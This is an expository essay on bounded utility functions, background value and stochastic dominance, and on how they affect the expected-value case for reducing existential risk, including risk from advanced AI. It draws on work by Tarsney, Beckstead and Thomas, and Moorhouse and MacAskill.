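# Bounded utility, background value and the case for reducing AI risk

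## Bounded utility, background value and the choice between a safe bet and a long shot

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. The standard advice is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. A utility function is bounded if all its numbers lie between two fixed limits. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about such limits since the eighteenth century, mostly over odd gambles with enormous prizes.

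Much of the case for devoting money and careers to existential risks (human extinction, or some comparably permanent ruin) rests on how good humanity's long future might be. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves names advanced AI among the sources of such risk, alongside nuclear weapons and synthetic biology. She notes that even a tiny cut in the probability of catastrophes on this scale could have a very high expected value. A ceiling on utility threatens that reasoning because it limits how much the size of the future can count.

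### Value, expected value and utility

In this debate, value means the total good in a world, added up over everyone in it. It is measured in life equivalents, each equal to the value of one typical good human life, so saving two people does twice as much good as saving one. Value in this sense has no upper limit, because a world can always hold one more good life.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online introduction to the subject, compares a charity that saves one person for sure with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation. A risk-neutral agent considers only expected value, so she gives to the second charity. She would be indifferent between a 1% chance of saving 100 lives and saving one life for certain.

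Expected utility theory is more permissive. It requires her to maximize the expectation of some utility function. If she cares about doing good, that function should rise with value, but it need not rise in a straight line. Suppose her utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. The sure thing's expected utility is then 1 and the gamble's is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, so she saves the one person. Her utility function flattens as the number of lives grows, and decision theorists call this flattening risk aversion.

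Flattening alone does not make a ceiling. Raise the prize above 10,000 lives and the same agent switches to the gamble. As Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out, a risk-averse utility function has an upper bound only if the extra utility from each further unit shrinks fast enough. A simple function that does have one is

U(v) = v / (v + k)

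where v is the value of the world and k is a fixed amount of value. Utility approaches 1 and never gets there. It is halfway up when v equals k, 90% of the way at 9k and 99% at 99k, so k sets the scale on which the function bends. Let k be 10¹⁰, or ten billion lives, somewhat more than the number of people now alive. Value itself goes on growing past that point. What levels off is the weight that further value carries in the agent's choices. (The formula only covers worlds whose total is zero or better, which is all the example below needs. Bad worlds would call for a floor as well.)

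### Why anyone would bound utility

The oldest reason for bounding utility comes from a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713. In its modern form, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units, where n is the number of flips. She has a half chance of winning 2 units, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many of them, so a risk-neutral player should give up any finite sum to play once. Yet she has a three in four chance of winning no more than 4 units.

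Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. This solves the puzzle for money prizes. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, the puzzle returns if the prizes grow fast enough to offset the diminishing returns, and only bounded utility functions avoid it however fast the prizes grow. With the function above and prizes in lives, the whole game is worth as much as a guaranteed prize of about 33 lives.

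Unbounded utility has a worse consequence than an infinite price. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two separate games of this kind, with tickets that are equally good before any coin is flipped. Whatever an agent with unbounded utility wins in the first game, she would swap it for a ticket to the second. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded. But his argument relies on the continuity axiom, roughly the assumption that for any middling outcome, some lottery between a better outcome and a worse one is exactly as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that anyone facing such a game may have reason to reject this axiom.

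Pascal's mugging does not require infinities. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal’s Mugging*, about an AI that calculates every probability and so ends up acting on tiny differences between far-fetched scenarios. In Bostrom's (2009) version, *Pascal’s mugging*, an unarmed mugger claims to have magical powers and promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), so the promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation. He hands the wallet over because his utility is unbounded and linear in happy days. If he instead had the bounded function, with k at ten billion days, no promise, however large, would be worth more to him than a millionth of a day, which is less than a tenth of a second.

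Bounded utility also has a drawback, as Beckstead and Thomas's example shows. A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by a thousandth. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living. Under the bounded function with k at ten billion years, she would stop after the thirteenth trade, with a 98.7% chance of 10¹³ years. Stopping there seems sensible, but it means refusing ten times as many years to avoid losing a thousandth of her chance, and she would still refuse the fourteenth trade if the devil offered any finite number of years.

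Beckstead and Thomas call that refusal timid and the willingness to keep accepting longer odds for larger payoffs reckless. They show that anyone who avoids both must give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Some people defend recklessness, which most of the literature calls fanaticism, including Wilkinson (2022) in *In defence of fanaticism*. People who adopt a bound have decided that timidity is less bad than the alternatives.

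### Background value and the running case

When a doctor chooses which of two patients to treat, her choice affects the patients but not how life went for the ancient Romans, or for any creatures that may live in distant galaxies. Value that depends on the present choice is called foreground value, and all other value is background value, or b. Nobody knows how much background value there is, because estimates of how many animals have ever lived are rough and it is hard to say how well their lives went. This ignorance is called background uncertainty.

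A risk-neutral agent can ignore b, because it adds the same amount to every option, but b matters to an agent with a bounded utility function. One extra life raises U by about 1/k in an otherwise empty world, and by about a quarter of that in a world that already holds k lives.

The first case is the empty one, where b = 0 and the choice is of the kind that *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) describes as a safe bet against a long shot. The safe bet saves s lives for certain. The long shot adds a probability p that humanity secures a long future worth x. If ten billion people live in each century for the next billion years, x is 10¹⁷ lives. It could be far larger. Bostrom has put the figure at 10⁵² for a civilization that settles most of the reachable universe and runs minds on computers.

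Risk-neutral agents take the long shot whenever p × x is greater than s. When s is one life and x is 10¹⁷, a probability above 10⁻¹⁷ is enough. For the bounded agent, the safe bet has utility s/(s + k) and the long shot has expected utility p × x/(x + k). The long shot wins if

p > [s / (s + k)] × (1 + k/x)

The first factor is almost exactly s/k when s is much smaller than k, and the second is almost exactly 1 when x is much larger than k. So for the long shot to be better, p has to exceed about s/k, which doesn't depend on x. The table gives the smallest probability at which the long shot beats saving one life.

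| Value of the future, x | Risk-neutral agent | Bounded agent, k = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁵² | 10⁻⁵² | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10⁵² multiplies the prize by 10³⁵ but leaves the bounded agent's threshold where it was. To her, a small probability p of any future, however large, is worth at most about p × k sure lives. Her effective cap, the most sure lives per unit of probability that any prize can be worth, is therefore k. A one-in-ten-billion chance of the 10¹⁷ future is worth ten million lives to the risk-neutral agent but only one to her. A bound therefore seems to undercut the priority of existential risk, because the argument for that priority depends on the size of x, which stops mattering to her above about k.

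The calculation assumes that the long future is lost unless the long shot succeeds. Suppose humanity already has a 90% chance of securing that future. The s lives will then most likely join a world that is already close to the ceiling, where they add almost nothing. The threshold falls to about a tenth of s/k, and the cap rises from 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹, which is still a million times smaller than x. Tarsney concludes more generally that someone with bounded utility who thinks extinction unlikely may prefer a tiny further cut in the risk to a life saved for sure. The running case keeps the prior chance of securing the long future at zero.

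### Small probabilities are not small stakes

One might argue that a single donor can ignore the bound on her utility function because she can shift the probability of catastrophe by only perhaps one in a trillion. Any smooth curve looks straight over a small enough stretch, so on this argument she can treat her utility function as a straight line.

The mistake is to treat a small change in probability as if it were a small change in value. Expected utility is linear in probability, whatever the shape of the utility function. The long shot adds p × [U(x) − U(0)], so halving p halves the expected utility it adds. But halving p doesn't change the difference in value between a world with the long future and a world without it. The utility function curves over that difference, so a low probability doesn't justify treating the function as linear.

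The formula shows how little p has to do with it. At low probabilities, the bounded agent values the long shot at about k/(x + k) of what a risk-neutral agent would. With x at 10¹⁷ that is one ten-millionth, and p appears nowhere in it. A government that could add one chance in a thousand of the long future would be buying 10¹⁴ lives by risk-neutral lights and about ten million by bounded ones. The donor with her one in a trillion buys 100,000 lives or a hundredth of a life. Both lose the same share. (Some rival theories do reshape probabilities. In Lara Buchak's, the agent runs them through a separate risk function before multiplying. Expected utility theory has no such step.)

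The charity with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is the opposite case because 1,000 lives is tiny relative to k, the scale on which the utility function bends, which is ten billion here. The much higher probability isn't what makes the difference. The bounded agent values the gamble at ten lives, to within about one part in ten million, and gives to the same charity as a risk-neutral agent. Her utility function is nearly linear across outcomes that differ by much less than k. The bound therefore weakens the case for reducing existential risk only if a future worth x is large relative to k, as it clearly is in an empty universe with k at ten billion.

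### Three views about the rest of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that the universe probably already contains so much value that everything humanity could add is a small change, and that a bounded function of total value is almost a straight line over a change that small. Tarsney proves that enough uncertainty about background value can give the option with the higher expected value at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Anyone with a reasonable attitude to risk should then choose that option. Others hold that value nobody can affect should have no bearing on a choice. Beckstead and Thomas use this idea to argue against bounded utility itself, while defenders of difference-making views try to respect it by applying the bound only to the change that people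 make.

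## The view that a vast universe makes bounded utility nearly linear

In the running case, the bounded agent cares little about the long future because her universe is otherwise empty. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the real universe is probably nothing like that. *No Easy Eutopia*, which they published in August 2025 with the research organization Forethought, is mostly about how hard it would be for a surviving humanity to reach a near-best future. The argument about bounds takes up a few paragraphs and doesn't depend on the rest of the paper.

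They begin with a choice that makes a bound attractive. One option guarantees a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people living in the solar system. The other gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Anyone who values the future in proportion to the resources it puts to good use must think the gamble vastly better, because humanity could in principle reach 20 billion galaxies and the utopia uses one star. A ceiling avoids that verdict. (They define amounts of value by which gambles are better than which, so their "bounded value" is bounded utility in the terms used here.)

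Proponents of this view think the ceiling on utility most naturally applies to the universe as a whole. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) writes such a view as f(Σvᵢ), where vᵢ is the wellbeing of individual i and f always rises but has an upper limit. The sum runs over everyone who could exist, with zero for those who never do. A person on Earth and an alien in a distant galaxy enter the sum in the same way.

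The next premise comes from cosmology. On the leading theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which may even be infinite. With that much space, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that vast numbers of other civilizations exist, many of them too far away to see. Everything humanity could ever do is then a tiny change to the total. And a concave function, meaning one that gets flatter as it rises, is nearly a straight line over a tiny change. So an agent with a bounded utility function should act almost exactly like one whose function has no bound. (Someone who caps only the difference humanity makes can reject the first premise, and the size of the universe then drops out.)

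### When a curve counts as straight

Let U′ be the slope of the utility function and U″ the rate at which the slope changes. Taylor's theorem gives the utility of adding a gain x to a background b:

U(b + x) − U(b) ≈ U′(b)x + ½U″(b)x² = U′(b)x × [1 − A(b)x/2]

Here A(b) is −U″(b)/U′(b), which economists call absolute risk aversion. The term U′(b)x is the utility the agent would gain if U were linear. Curvature reduces this gain by a fraction of about A(b)x/2. She can ignore the reduction if x is much smaller than 1/A(b), which is what "small" has to mean in this argument. A gain of 10¹⁷ lives is small if 1/A(b) is 10²⁰ but enormous if 1/A(b) is 10¹⁰.

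The expansion describes the curve only near b, and the curve could bend sharply further along. To rule that out, A has to stay low all the way from b to b + x. If A never exceeds M on that stretch, the slope at a distance t from b is at least U′(b)(1 − Mt). Adding up the slopes shows that the true gain lies between U′(b)x(1 − Mx/2) and U′(b)x.

The argument works only if A(b) is tiny when b is huge. Concavity doesn't guarantee this, since for some bounded functions A(b) is as large at 10²⁰ lives as it is at zero. For the function in the running case, A(b) does fall as b grows.

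### The running case in a full universe

For U(v) = v/(v + k), the slope is k/(v + k)² and the absolute risk aversion is 2/(v + k). More background therefore always means less curvature. No approximation is necessary, because the gain works out exactly:

U(b + x) − U(b) = kx / [(b + k)(b + k + x)]

Dividing this by the slope at b, which is k/(b + k)², converts it from utility into lives. A gain of x counts as

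x / (1 + x/(b + k))

If k is still 10¹⁰ and x is still 10¹⁷, and the agent knows that the rest of the universe holds b = 10²⁰ life equivalents, then x/(b + k) is one thousandth and curvature reduces the value of the long future by 0.1%. The Taylor estimate, A(b)x/2, gives the same figure.

| Background value, b | What a gain of 10¹⁷ lives counts as | Lost to curvature | Smallest probability that beats saving one life |
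|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁰ | 99.99999% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹³ | 10¹³ | 99.99% | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 50% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10²⁰ | 9.99 × 10¹⁶ | 0.1% | 1.001 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

However large x is, x/(1 + x/(b + k)) stays below b + k, so the background raises the effective cap from k to b + k but does not remove it. Bostrom's future of 10⁵² lives would count as about 10²⁰, so a background that makes the curve nearly straight for the smaller future barely straightens it for the larger one.

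The important quantity is the size of b relative to x. Suppose the universe contains n other civilizations, each worth as much as humanity's long future, and k is negligible beside them. Then b = nx and the long future loses a share 1/(n + 1). With a thousand such civilizations the loss is 0.1%, whether each is worth 10¹⁷ lives or 10⁵². People can therefore hold this view while knowing little about how good the long future could be, as long as they think it would be one of very many.

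Forethought adds that a bounded agent in a large universe would still care much more about losses than gains, but with this function she would care only slightly more when the changes are small compared with b. A loss of y counts as y/(1 − y/(b + k)), so if b is 10²⁰, losing 10¹⁷ lives matters only 0.2% more than gaining them. The asymmetry becomes large when the loss would destroy much of the background.

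### Why it does not matter that each life adds so little

With b at 10²⁰, the agent's utility is already within one part in ten billion of the ceiling. Saving a life raises it by about 10⁻³⁰, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ in an empty universe. The small size of this gain doesn't by itself show that nothing she does is worthwhile. Forethought comes close to that conclusion when it says that the case for strong longtermism based on the future's huge upside disappears if the world is already near the upper bound.

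But the long future adds about 10⁻¹³, which is still 10¹⁷ times what one life adds. An agent choosing between the safe bet and the long shot needs only that ratio, because the unit of utility is arbitrary and multiplying every utility by 10³⁰ wouldn't change her preferences. Against this background, the utility each option adds is very nearly its expected gain in lives multiplied by a slope of about 10⁻³⁰. The slope is the same for both options, so it can't favor either. Going from the empty universe to the full one divides the utility a life adds by 10²⁰ but divides the utility the long future adds by only about 10¹³, so the long shot now wins at a much lower probability.

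This works only within a single utility function. Suppose she also cares about keeping her promises, and measures that on a separate scale that background value doesn't affect. Then it matters a lot whether a life adds 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻³⁰. It also matters if she divides her confidence between a bounded theory and an unbounded one and has to put them on a common scale, which *No Easy Eutopia* calls "very thorny".

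### What the bound still rules out

MacAskill had discussed upper bounds a few months earlier in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagined a "common-sense eutopia", a very large and happy society that never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years. Humanity could affect roughly 10²² stars, so a risk-neutral agent should prefer a one in 10²² chance of an ideal society around all of them, with extinction otherwise, to the eutopia for certain. MacAskill called this the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism. He found such gambles hard to accept even when the probabilities were not tiny, such as a 10% chance of a eutopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction.

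Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, replied that if the ceiling is high enough, futures can still be many orders of magnitude better than the present. MacAskill answered that people accept a ceiling because of common-sense intuitions, and that those intuitions imply one that is "really low in cosmic scales". With a ceiling that low, the solar-system eutopia would already be more than halfway to it.

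A low bound on utility does little to stop an agent from gambling a eutopia on a tiny chance of an ideal society if the universe already contains enough value elsewhere. Suppose the eutopia has a hundred billion people at a time, each living for a century, which makes 5 × 10¹⁸ lives over five billion years. If k equals that number, the eutopia's utility in an otherwise empty universe is exactly half the maximum, and the agent refuses the gamble unless the chance of the ideal society is better than about one half. If the universe also contains a thousand civilizations, each as valuable as the ideal society, her threshold drops to 1.001 in 10²², and she accepts nearly the same gamble that the bound was supposed to rule out.

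Pascal has the same problem with his mugger. In an empty universe, the bound on his utility made the mugger's promise almost worthless. Against a background of 10²⁰ happy days, the promise is worth 99 days, so he hands over his wallet.

The bound still limits the value of infinite games. With 10²⁰ lives in the background, the St. Petersburg game is worth about 66 lives, compared with 33 without them. Mogensen gave a reason for bounding utility that depends only on such cases. He argued that the axioms of expected utility theory require a bound when they are extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. MacAskill agreed. Someone who accepts a bound for that reason can welcome the argument from a vast universe, but the argument removes most of the protection that a bound was meant to give the eutopia. MacAskill described the whole area as a mess and said he had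 no positive view that excited him.

### Theories of value that are not sums

A bounded utility function is a nonlinear function of the total good, but other theories don't use a total at all. Average utilitarianism, for instance, judges a world by the mean welfare of everyone in it. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that a large enough background population makes many such theories behave like additive theories. They credit Carl Shulman with sketching the idea in a 2014 blog post.

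Suppose ten billion people exist, all with welfare 1. One policy raises everyone to 2, and another adds n people with welfare 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers the first policy however large n is, because the second cannot raise the average above 1.5. But if the world also contains 10²⁰ animals whose welfare averages zero, the average utilitarian prefers the second policy once n exceeds about 6.7 billion.

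The reason is simple arithmetic. If N background lives have average welfare a, adding n people at welfare w makes the new average

(Na + nw) / (N + n) = a + n(w − a)/(N + n)

When n is much smaller than N, the change is about n(w − a)/N. N is the same for every option, so the average utilitarian ranks options by n(w − a). This is critical-level utilitarianism, in which each new person counts for the amount by which their welfare exceeds a fixed level, here a. If average background welfare is zero, the result is ordinary total utilitarianism.

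The exact change can also be written as 1/N times n(w − a)/(1 + n/N). This has the same form as x/(1 + x/(b + k)), with N in place of b + k. The change also remains capped, since no number of new people can raise the average by more than w − a.

Tarsney and Thomas obtain the same limit for variable value views, on which extra lives count for less as the population grows. Several egalitarian theories turn into prioritarianism, a sum in which benefits to the worse off get extra weight. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism orders people from worst off to best off and gives each a fixed fraction of the weight of the person before. With a large background, it instead comes to give absolute priority to the worse off. In some cases, adding one excellent life slightly below the best in the background does so much harm that no number of even better lives could make up for it, a conclusion Tarsney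 and Thomas call crazy.

A theory that depends on the background also lets outsiders influence what its followers should do. In one example, total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy want the average utilitarians of the Milky Way to maximize total welfare. They create an astronomical number of small animals whose lives are close to neutral in value, and send proof to the Milky Way. From then on, the average utilitarians there have to choose as total utilitarians would.

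### How large the real background is

Earth's past alone provides a large background population, even without aliens. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. At least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive today, and Tarsney and Thomas assume that earlier numbers were no lower and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the dinosaurs died out. The same method gives 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the last 500 million years.

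Perhaps a mouse should count for less than a person. If it counts for one fiftieth of a person, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested, the figure for mammals falls to about 10¹⁶. Weighting by lifespan and by neurons in the cortex brings the figure down to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population.

These numbers support the argument much better for average utilitarians than for bounded agents. Under average utilitarianism, a background of 10²⁰ lives shrinks everyone else's effect on the average, even if those lives have zero welfare. For a bounded agent, b is total value, so such lives add nothing to it. Tarsney and Thomas think that the average welfare of past animals is probably close to zero, and plausibly negative, because so many die young. The case for near-linear bounded utility therefore has to rest mainly on other civilizations, as it does in *No Easy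 Eutopia*.

The evidence here is much weaker. The whole universe seems to be at least 154 times as large as the part humanity could ever reach. If civilizations elsewhere fill space as densely as humanity would, with equally good lives, the curvature of the utility function reduces the value of humanity's future by at most 1/154, or about 0.65%. But Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of such civilizations entirely speculative, and say their average welfare could be very high, very low or anything in between.

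In an infinite universe, b may be infinite and positive. Utility is then at its upper bound whatever anyone does, so the bounded agent is indifferent between all her options. For the theories they study, Tarsney and Thomas suggest comparing infinite populations that differ only finitely by applying the limiting theory to the difference. The same method would make the bounded agent exactly risk-neutral, but it has to be added to her theory because it doesn't follow from the formula.

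Someone might shrink the background by counting only lives in her own causal future, the region her actions could in principle affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better and sets people with identical values against each other. In their example, Ann and Bob are both average utilitarians who ignore the past. Ann can create one person with welfare 0 who will die before Bob acts, or one with welfare −1 who will still be alive. Bob then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If Ann picks the first person, Bob will choose the single life at 6, for an average of 3 by her count. If she picks the second, he will choose the three lives, for an average of 3.5. So she creates the worse life, although both would have preferred the first person followed by the three.

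Even with this restriction, the background is sizeable. Most choices hardly change how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century, and the same conservative method gives an estimate of 10¹² wild mammals for that period.

### Ranking outcomes and taking risks

Two theories can agree about which outcome is better but disagree about how much better it is. Tarsney and Thomas call agreement about which outcome is better "ordinal" and agreement about how much better it is "cardinal". Their earlier draft (Tarsney and Thomas 2022) defined convergence by rankings alone. The published version also covers ratios between differences in value, which any result about risk needs.

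If the second of the two policies adds 10¹⁷ people, a background of about 3.3 billion lives at zero is enough for average and total utilitarians to rank the policies the same way. With a background of 10¹³ such lives, they still agree that adding the people is better than raising everyone's welfare, but the total utilitarian thinks it does 15 million times as much good and the average utilitarian only about 1,500 times. The total utilitarian would therefore choose a one-in-a-million chance of the larger population over higher welfare for everyone now, while the average utilitarian would choose the higher welfare. Their estimates agree to within about 0.1% once the background reaches 10²⁰ lives.

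This assumes that critical-level and average utilitarians both maximize expected value. Tarsney and Thomas point to foundational arguments for doing so on critical-level views, but for average utilitarianism they can say only that it seems a natural default. An average utilitarian could rank all outcomes that are certain as they describe and still be very averse to risk.

Every increasing function of total value ranks sure outcomes in the same order, whether or not it is bounded and however much background value there is. A bounded agent and a risk-neutral one therefore disagree only about gambles, and a theorem about how they rank sure outcomes can't resolve that disagreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument is about the shape of the utility curve, as it must be.

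To see what cardinal agreement implies for existential risk, Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much average welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the probability of catastrophe. They assume a present population of ten billion with average welfare 1, a future population of 10¹⁷ with average welfare 2, a background population with average welfare 0, and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The table gives the exchange rate in welfare per unit of probability, and the last column applies it to a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk.

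| Background lives | Exchange rate for an average utilitarian | Average welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 4,001 | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁷ | 0.02 |

A total utilitarian would give up 0.02 in all three cases. With 10¹³ background lives, the average utilitarian already cares two thousand times as much about catastrophe as she would with none, but this has little to do with the number of future people at stake. Doubling that number would barely change her exchange rate, while doubling the number of past animals would roughly double it.

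## The view that uncertainty about the rest of the universe makes expected value binding

Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument works only if the rest of the universe holds a great deal of positive value. Someone who thinks animal lives have about zero value on average, and who doubts that other civilizations exist, has little reason to accept it. Tarsney's argument works even if the background total is as likely to be negative as positive, but it requires the agent to be very unsure what that total is.

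*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) shows that, given enough uncertainty about the rest of the universe, everyone should prefer many of the gambles that have higher expected value, whatever their attitude to risk. This holds for bounded utility functions, however low the bound, and for theories that reject expected utility. But for any given amount of uncertainty, some probabilities are so small that no prize can make a long shot compulsory. Tarsney later returned to the subject in *Expected Value, to a Point* (*Noûs*).

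### A rule that nearly every theory accepts

One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin. The heads ticket pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails, while the tails ticket pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. The tails ticket dominates even though it pays less if the coin lands heads, because both tickets have a one in two chance of paying at least $1 and only the tails ticket can pay $2.

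The argument's only rule of rational choice is never to pick an option that another available option dominates. This rule is hard to reject. If the tails ticket paid its $2 on heads instead, it would do at least as well as the heads ticket however the coin landed. Someone who cares only about what she might win, and how likely she is to win it, has no reason to mind which side of the coin pays her. Tarsney adds that it is hard to see how anyone could reason her way to the dominated option, because however good that option might turn out to be, the other is at least as likely to be at least that good.

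Expected utility theory obeys the rule for every increasing utility function. For a bounded one, expected utility is

E[U] = (lowest utility) + ∫ U′(t) × Pr(value ≥ t) dt

The slope U′ is positive, so raising the chance of reaching any level t raises the total. Buchak's theory replaces each probability in the integral with an increasing function of it, so the total still rises. These theories give the levels different weights, but a dominant option is at least as likely to reach every level. The original version of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose, allowed violations of dominance, and largely for that reason it was replaced by a version that doesn't. Philosophers have challenged the dominance rule only in special cases, such as gambles with no finite expected value and outcomes that can't be compared.

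On its own, the rule requires very little. It doesn't require an agent to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten, because the second option is slightly more likely to save at least one. It also doesn't rank the safe bet against the long shot, because the safe bet has the better chance of saving at least s lives and the long shot has the better chance of saving more than s.

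### How an uncertain background creates dominance

Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take what Tarsney calls the Basic Gamble, which saves two lives if a fair coin lands heads and causes one death if it lands tails. The gamble is worth half a life in expectation. Neither option dominates the other, because the gamble is more likely to save two lives and doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death.

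Now suppose she cares about the total value of the world and doesn't know how much of it there is apart from her choice. Let g be the probability density of the background b, and assume that b is independent both of what she does and of how the coin lands. Pick any level t of total value. The gamble gets the world to t if the coin lands heads and the background falls short of t by two lives or less. It keeps the world from t if the coin lands tails and the background would have reached t with less than one life to spare. So the gamble raises her chance of reaching t if

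½ × Pr(t − 2 ≤ b < t) > ½ × Pr(t ≤ b < t + 1)

and it dominates doing nothing if this is true for every t.

The interval on the left is twice as wide, so the inequality can fail only if the average of g over the narrower interval is at least twice its average over the wider one. If g has a single peak, this can happen only below the peak, where g is rising. A background whose density never changes by more than a factor of two over any stretch of three lives therefore guarantees dominance.

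A convenient example is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls away exponentially on both sides:

g(b) = e^(−|b − μ|/ρ) / 2ρ

μ is the center and ρ sets the spread. The center doesn't affect dominance, because moving it shifts every option's prospects by the same amount. A background centered on minus 10²⁰ lives works as well as one centered on plus 10²⁰. Well below the center, the inequality becomes 1 − e^(−2/ρ) > e^(1/ρ) − 1, which holds when ρ exceeds about 2.08. At that value, half of the distribution lies within a range of about 2.9 lives, so even an agent this close to certain about the rest of the universe would have to take the gamble.

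Tarsney uses a wider Laplace background, with a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero, which makes ρ about 167. This is still far too narrow for anyone who cares about the whole universe. He also varies the gamble. It still has a one in two chance of causing a death, but it saves two lives with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is positive when p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing when p is above 0.25226. By the same method, doing nothing dominates the gamble when p is below about 0.2478. The agent's attitude to risk can affect her choice only when p is between these two dominance thresholds.

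If the prize is instead 2,000 lives, the gamble has positive expected value once p exceeds 0.00025, but it dominates only from about p = 0.0030, twelve times higher. At that probability it saves six lives in expectation and gives up half a life. A still larger prize would barely lower the probability needed for dominance, because a gain of 2,000 lives is already twelve times ρ. At the values of t where dominance could fail, a gain that large already lifts nearly every background that falls short of t past it.

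The exact thickness of the tails matters less than one might expect. A Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails than a Laplace with the same 95% interval, and using it moves the thresholds to 0.25969 and 0.0095.

Tarsney uses a story to explain how ignorance about distant creatures could decide a choice that has no effect on them. Methuselah, the only sentient being there will ever be, can have 100 happy years for sure or a 10% chance of 1,500. It seems reasonable for him to choose either. Then he learns that after he has chosen, a box will draw a number from a Laplace distribution centered on zero with ρ of 10,000, and add that many happy years to his life, or unhappy years if the number is negative. He can no longer defend the sure thing by saying that it guarantees him 100 years, because it now gives him only a 50% chance of at least 100. The gamble gives him a 50.2% chance, and it also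 gives him a higher chance of reaching any other total.

Tarsney then imagines Alice, a utilitarian with the same two options for doing good and the same uncertainty about total welfare elsewhere. She doesn't care whose years they are, so he concludes that she is in the same position as Methuselah and should take the gamble too.

### How much uncertainty a choice requires

Tarsney generalizes the example in two theorems. For two options O and P, ignoring the background for now, let Δ(t) be the chance that O yields at least t minus the chance that P does. Let Δ⁺ be the positive part of Δ and Δ⁻ the size of its negative part. The area under Δ⁺ is O's expected advantage, and the area under Δ⁻ is its expected disadvantage. O's expected value minus P's is the first area minus the second.

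The other ingredient is how quickly the background density changes. Let L be roughly the distance between the best and worst foreground outcomes, and let rate(O, P, g) be the largest ratio between the values of g at two points less than L apart. The Sufficiency Theorem is

∫Δ⁺(t) dt / ∫Δ⁻(t) dt > rate(O, P, g)  ⇒  O stochastically dominates P

Once the background is included, the difference between the options at each level of total value is an average of Δ weighted by g. In the worst case, all of O's advantage gets the smallest weight in a window of length L and all of its disadvantage gets the largest. O still comes out ahead at every level if the ratio of its advantage to its disadvantage is greater than the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest in every such window. In the Basic Gamble, the advantage has area 1, the disadvantage has area ½, and L is 3, so O comes out ahead if g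 varies by less than a factor of two across any span of three lives.

The theorem is useful only if the rate is finite. Tarsney says that a background has large tails if its proportional slope, |g′|/g, never exceeds some number r. The rate is then at most e^(rL). Stretching the distribution to c times its width divides r by c, so the rate falls toward 1 as the uncertainty grows, and any given advantage in expected value is enough once the uncertainty is great enough. If the interquartile range (IQR, the width of the middle half of the distribution) is ten times L, the rate is about 1.15 for a Laplace background and 1.22 for a Cauchy. A normal distribution doesn't have large tails, because its proportional slope keeps growing with distance from the center.

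The economists Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) independently found the same phenomenon. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, they prove that whenever X has a higher finite expected value than Y, some independent background Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z. A background can never make the option with the lower expected value dominant. For any finite list of gambles with different expected values and well-behaved tails, a single background can be wide enough to make each gamble dominate every gamble with a lower expected value.

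The background they construct is nearly normal, with a small heavier-tailed component mixed in. For a bet that wins $100 or loses $50 at even odds, which is the Basic Gamble in dollars and scaled up fifty times, their Z is 97.8% normal and has a standard deviation of $4,551. A Laplace background would need a standard deviation of only about $147.

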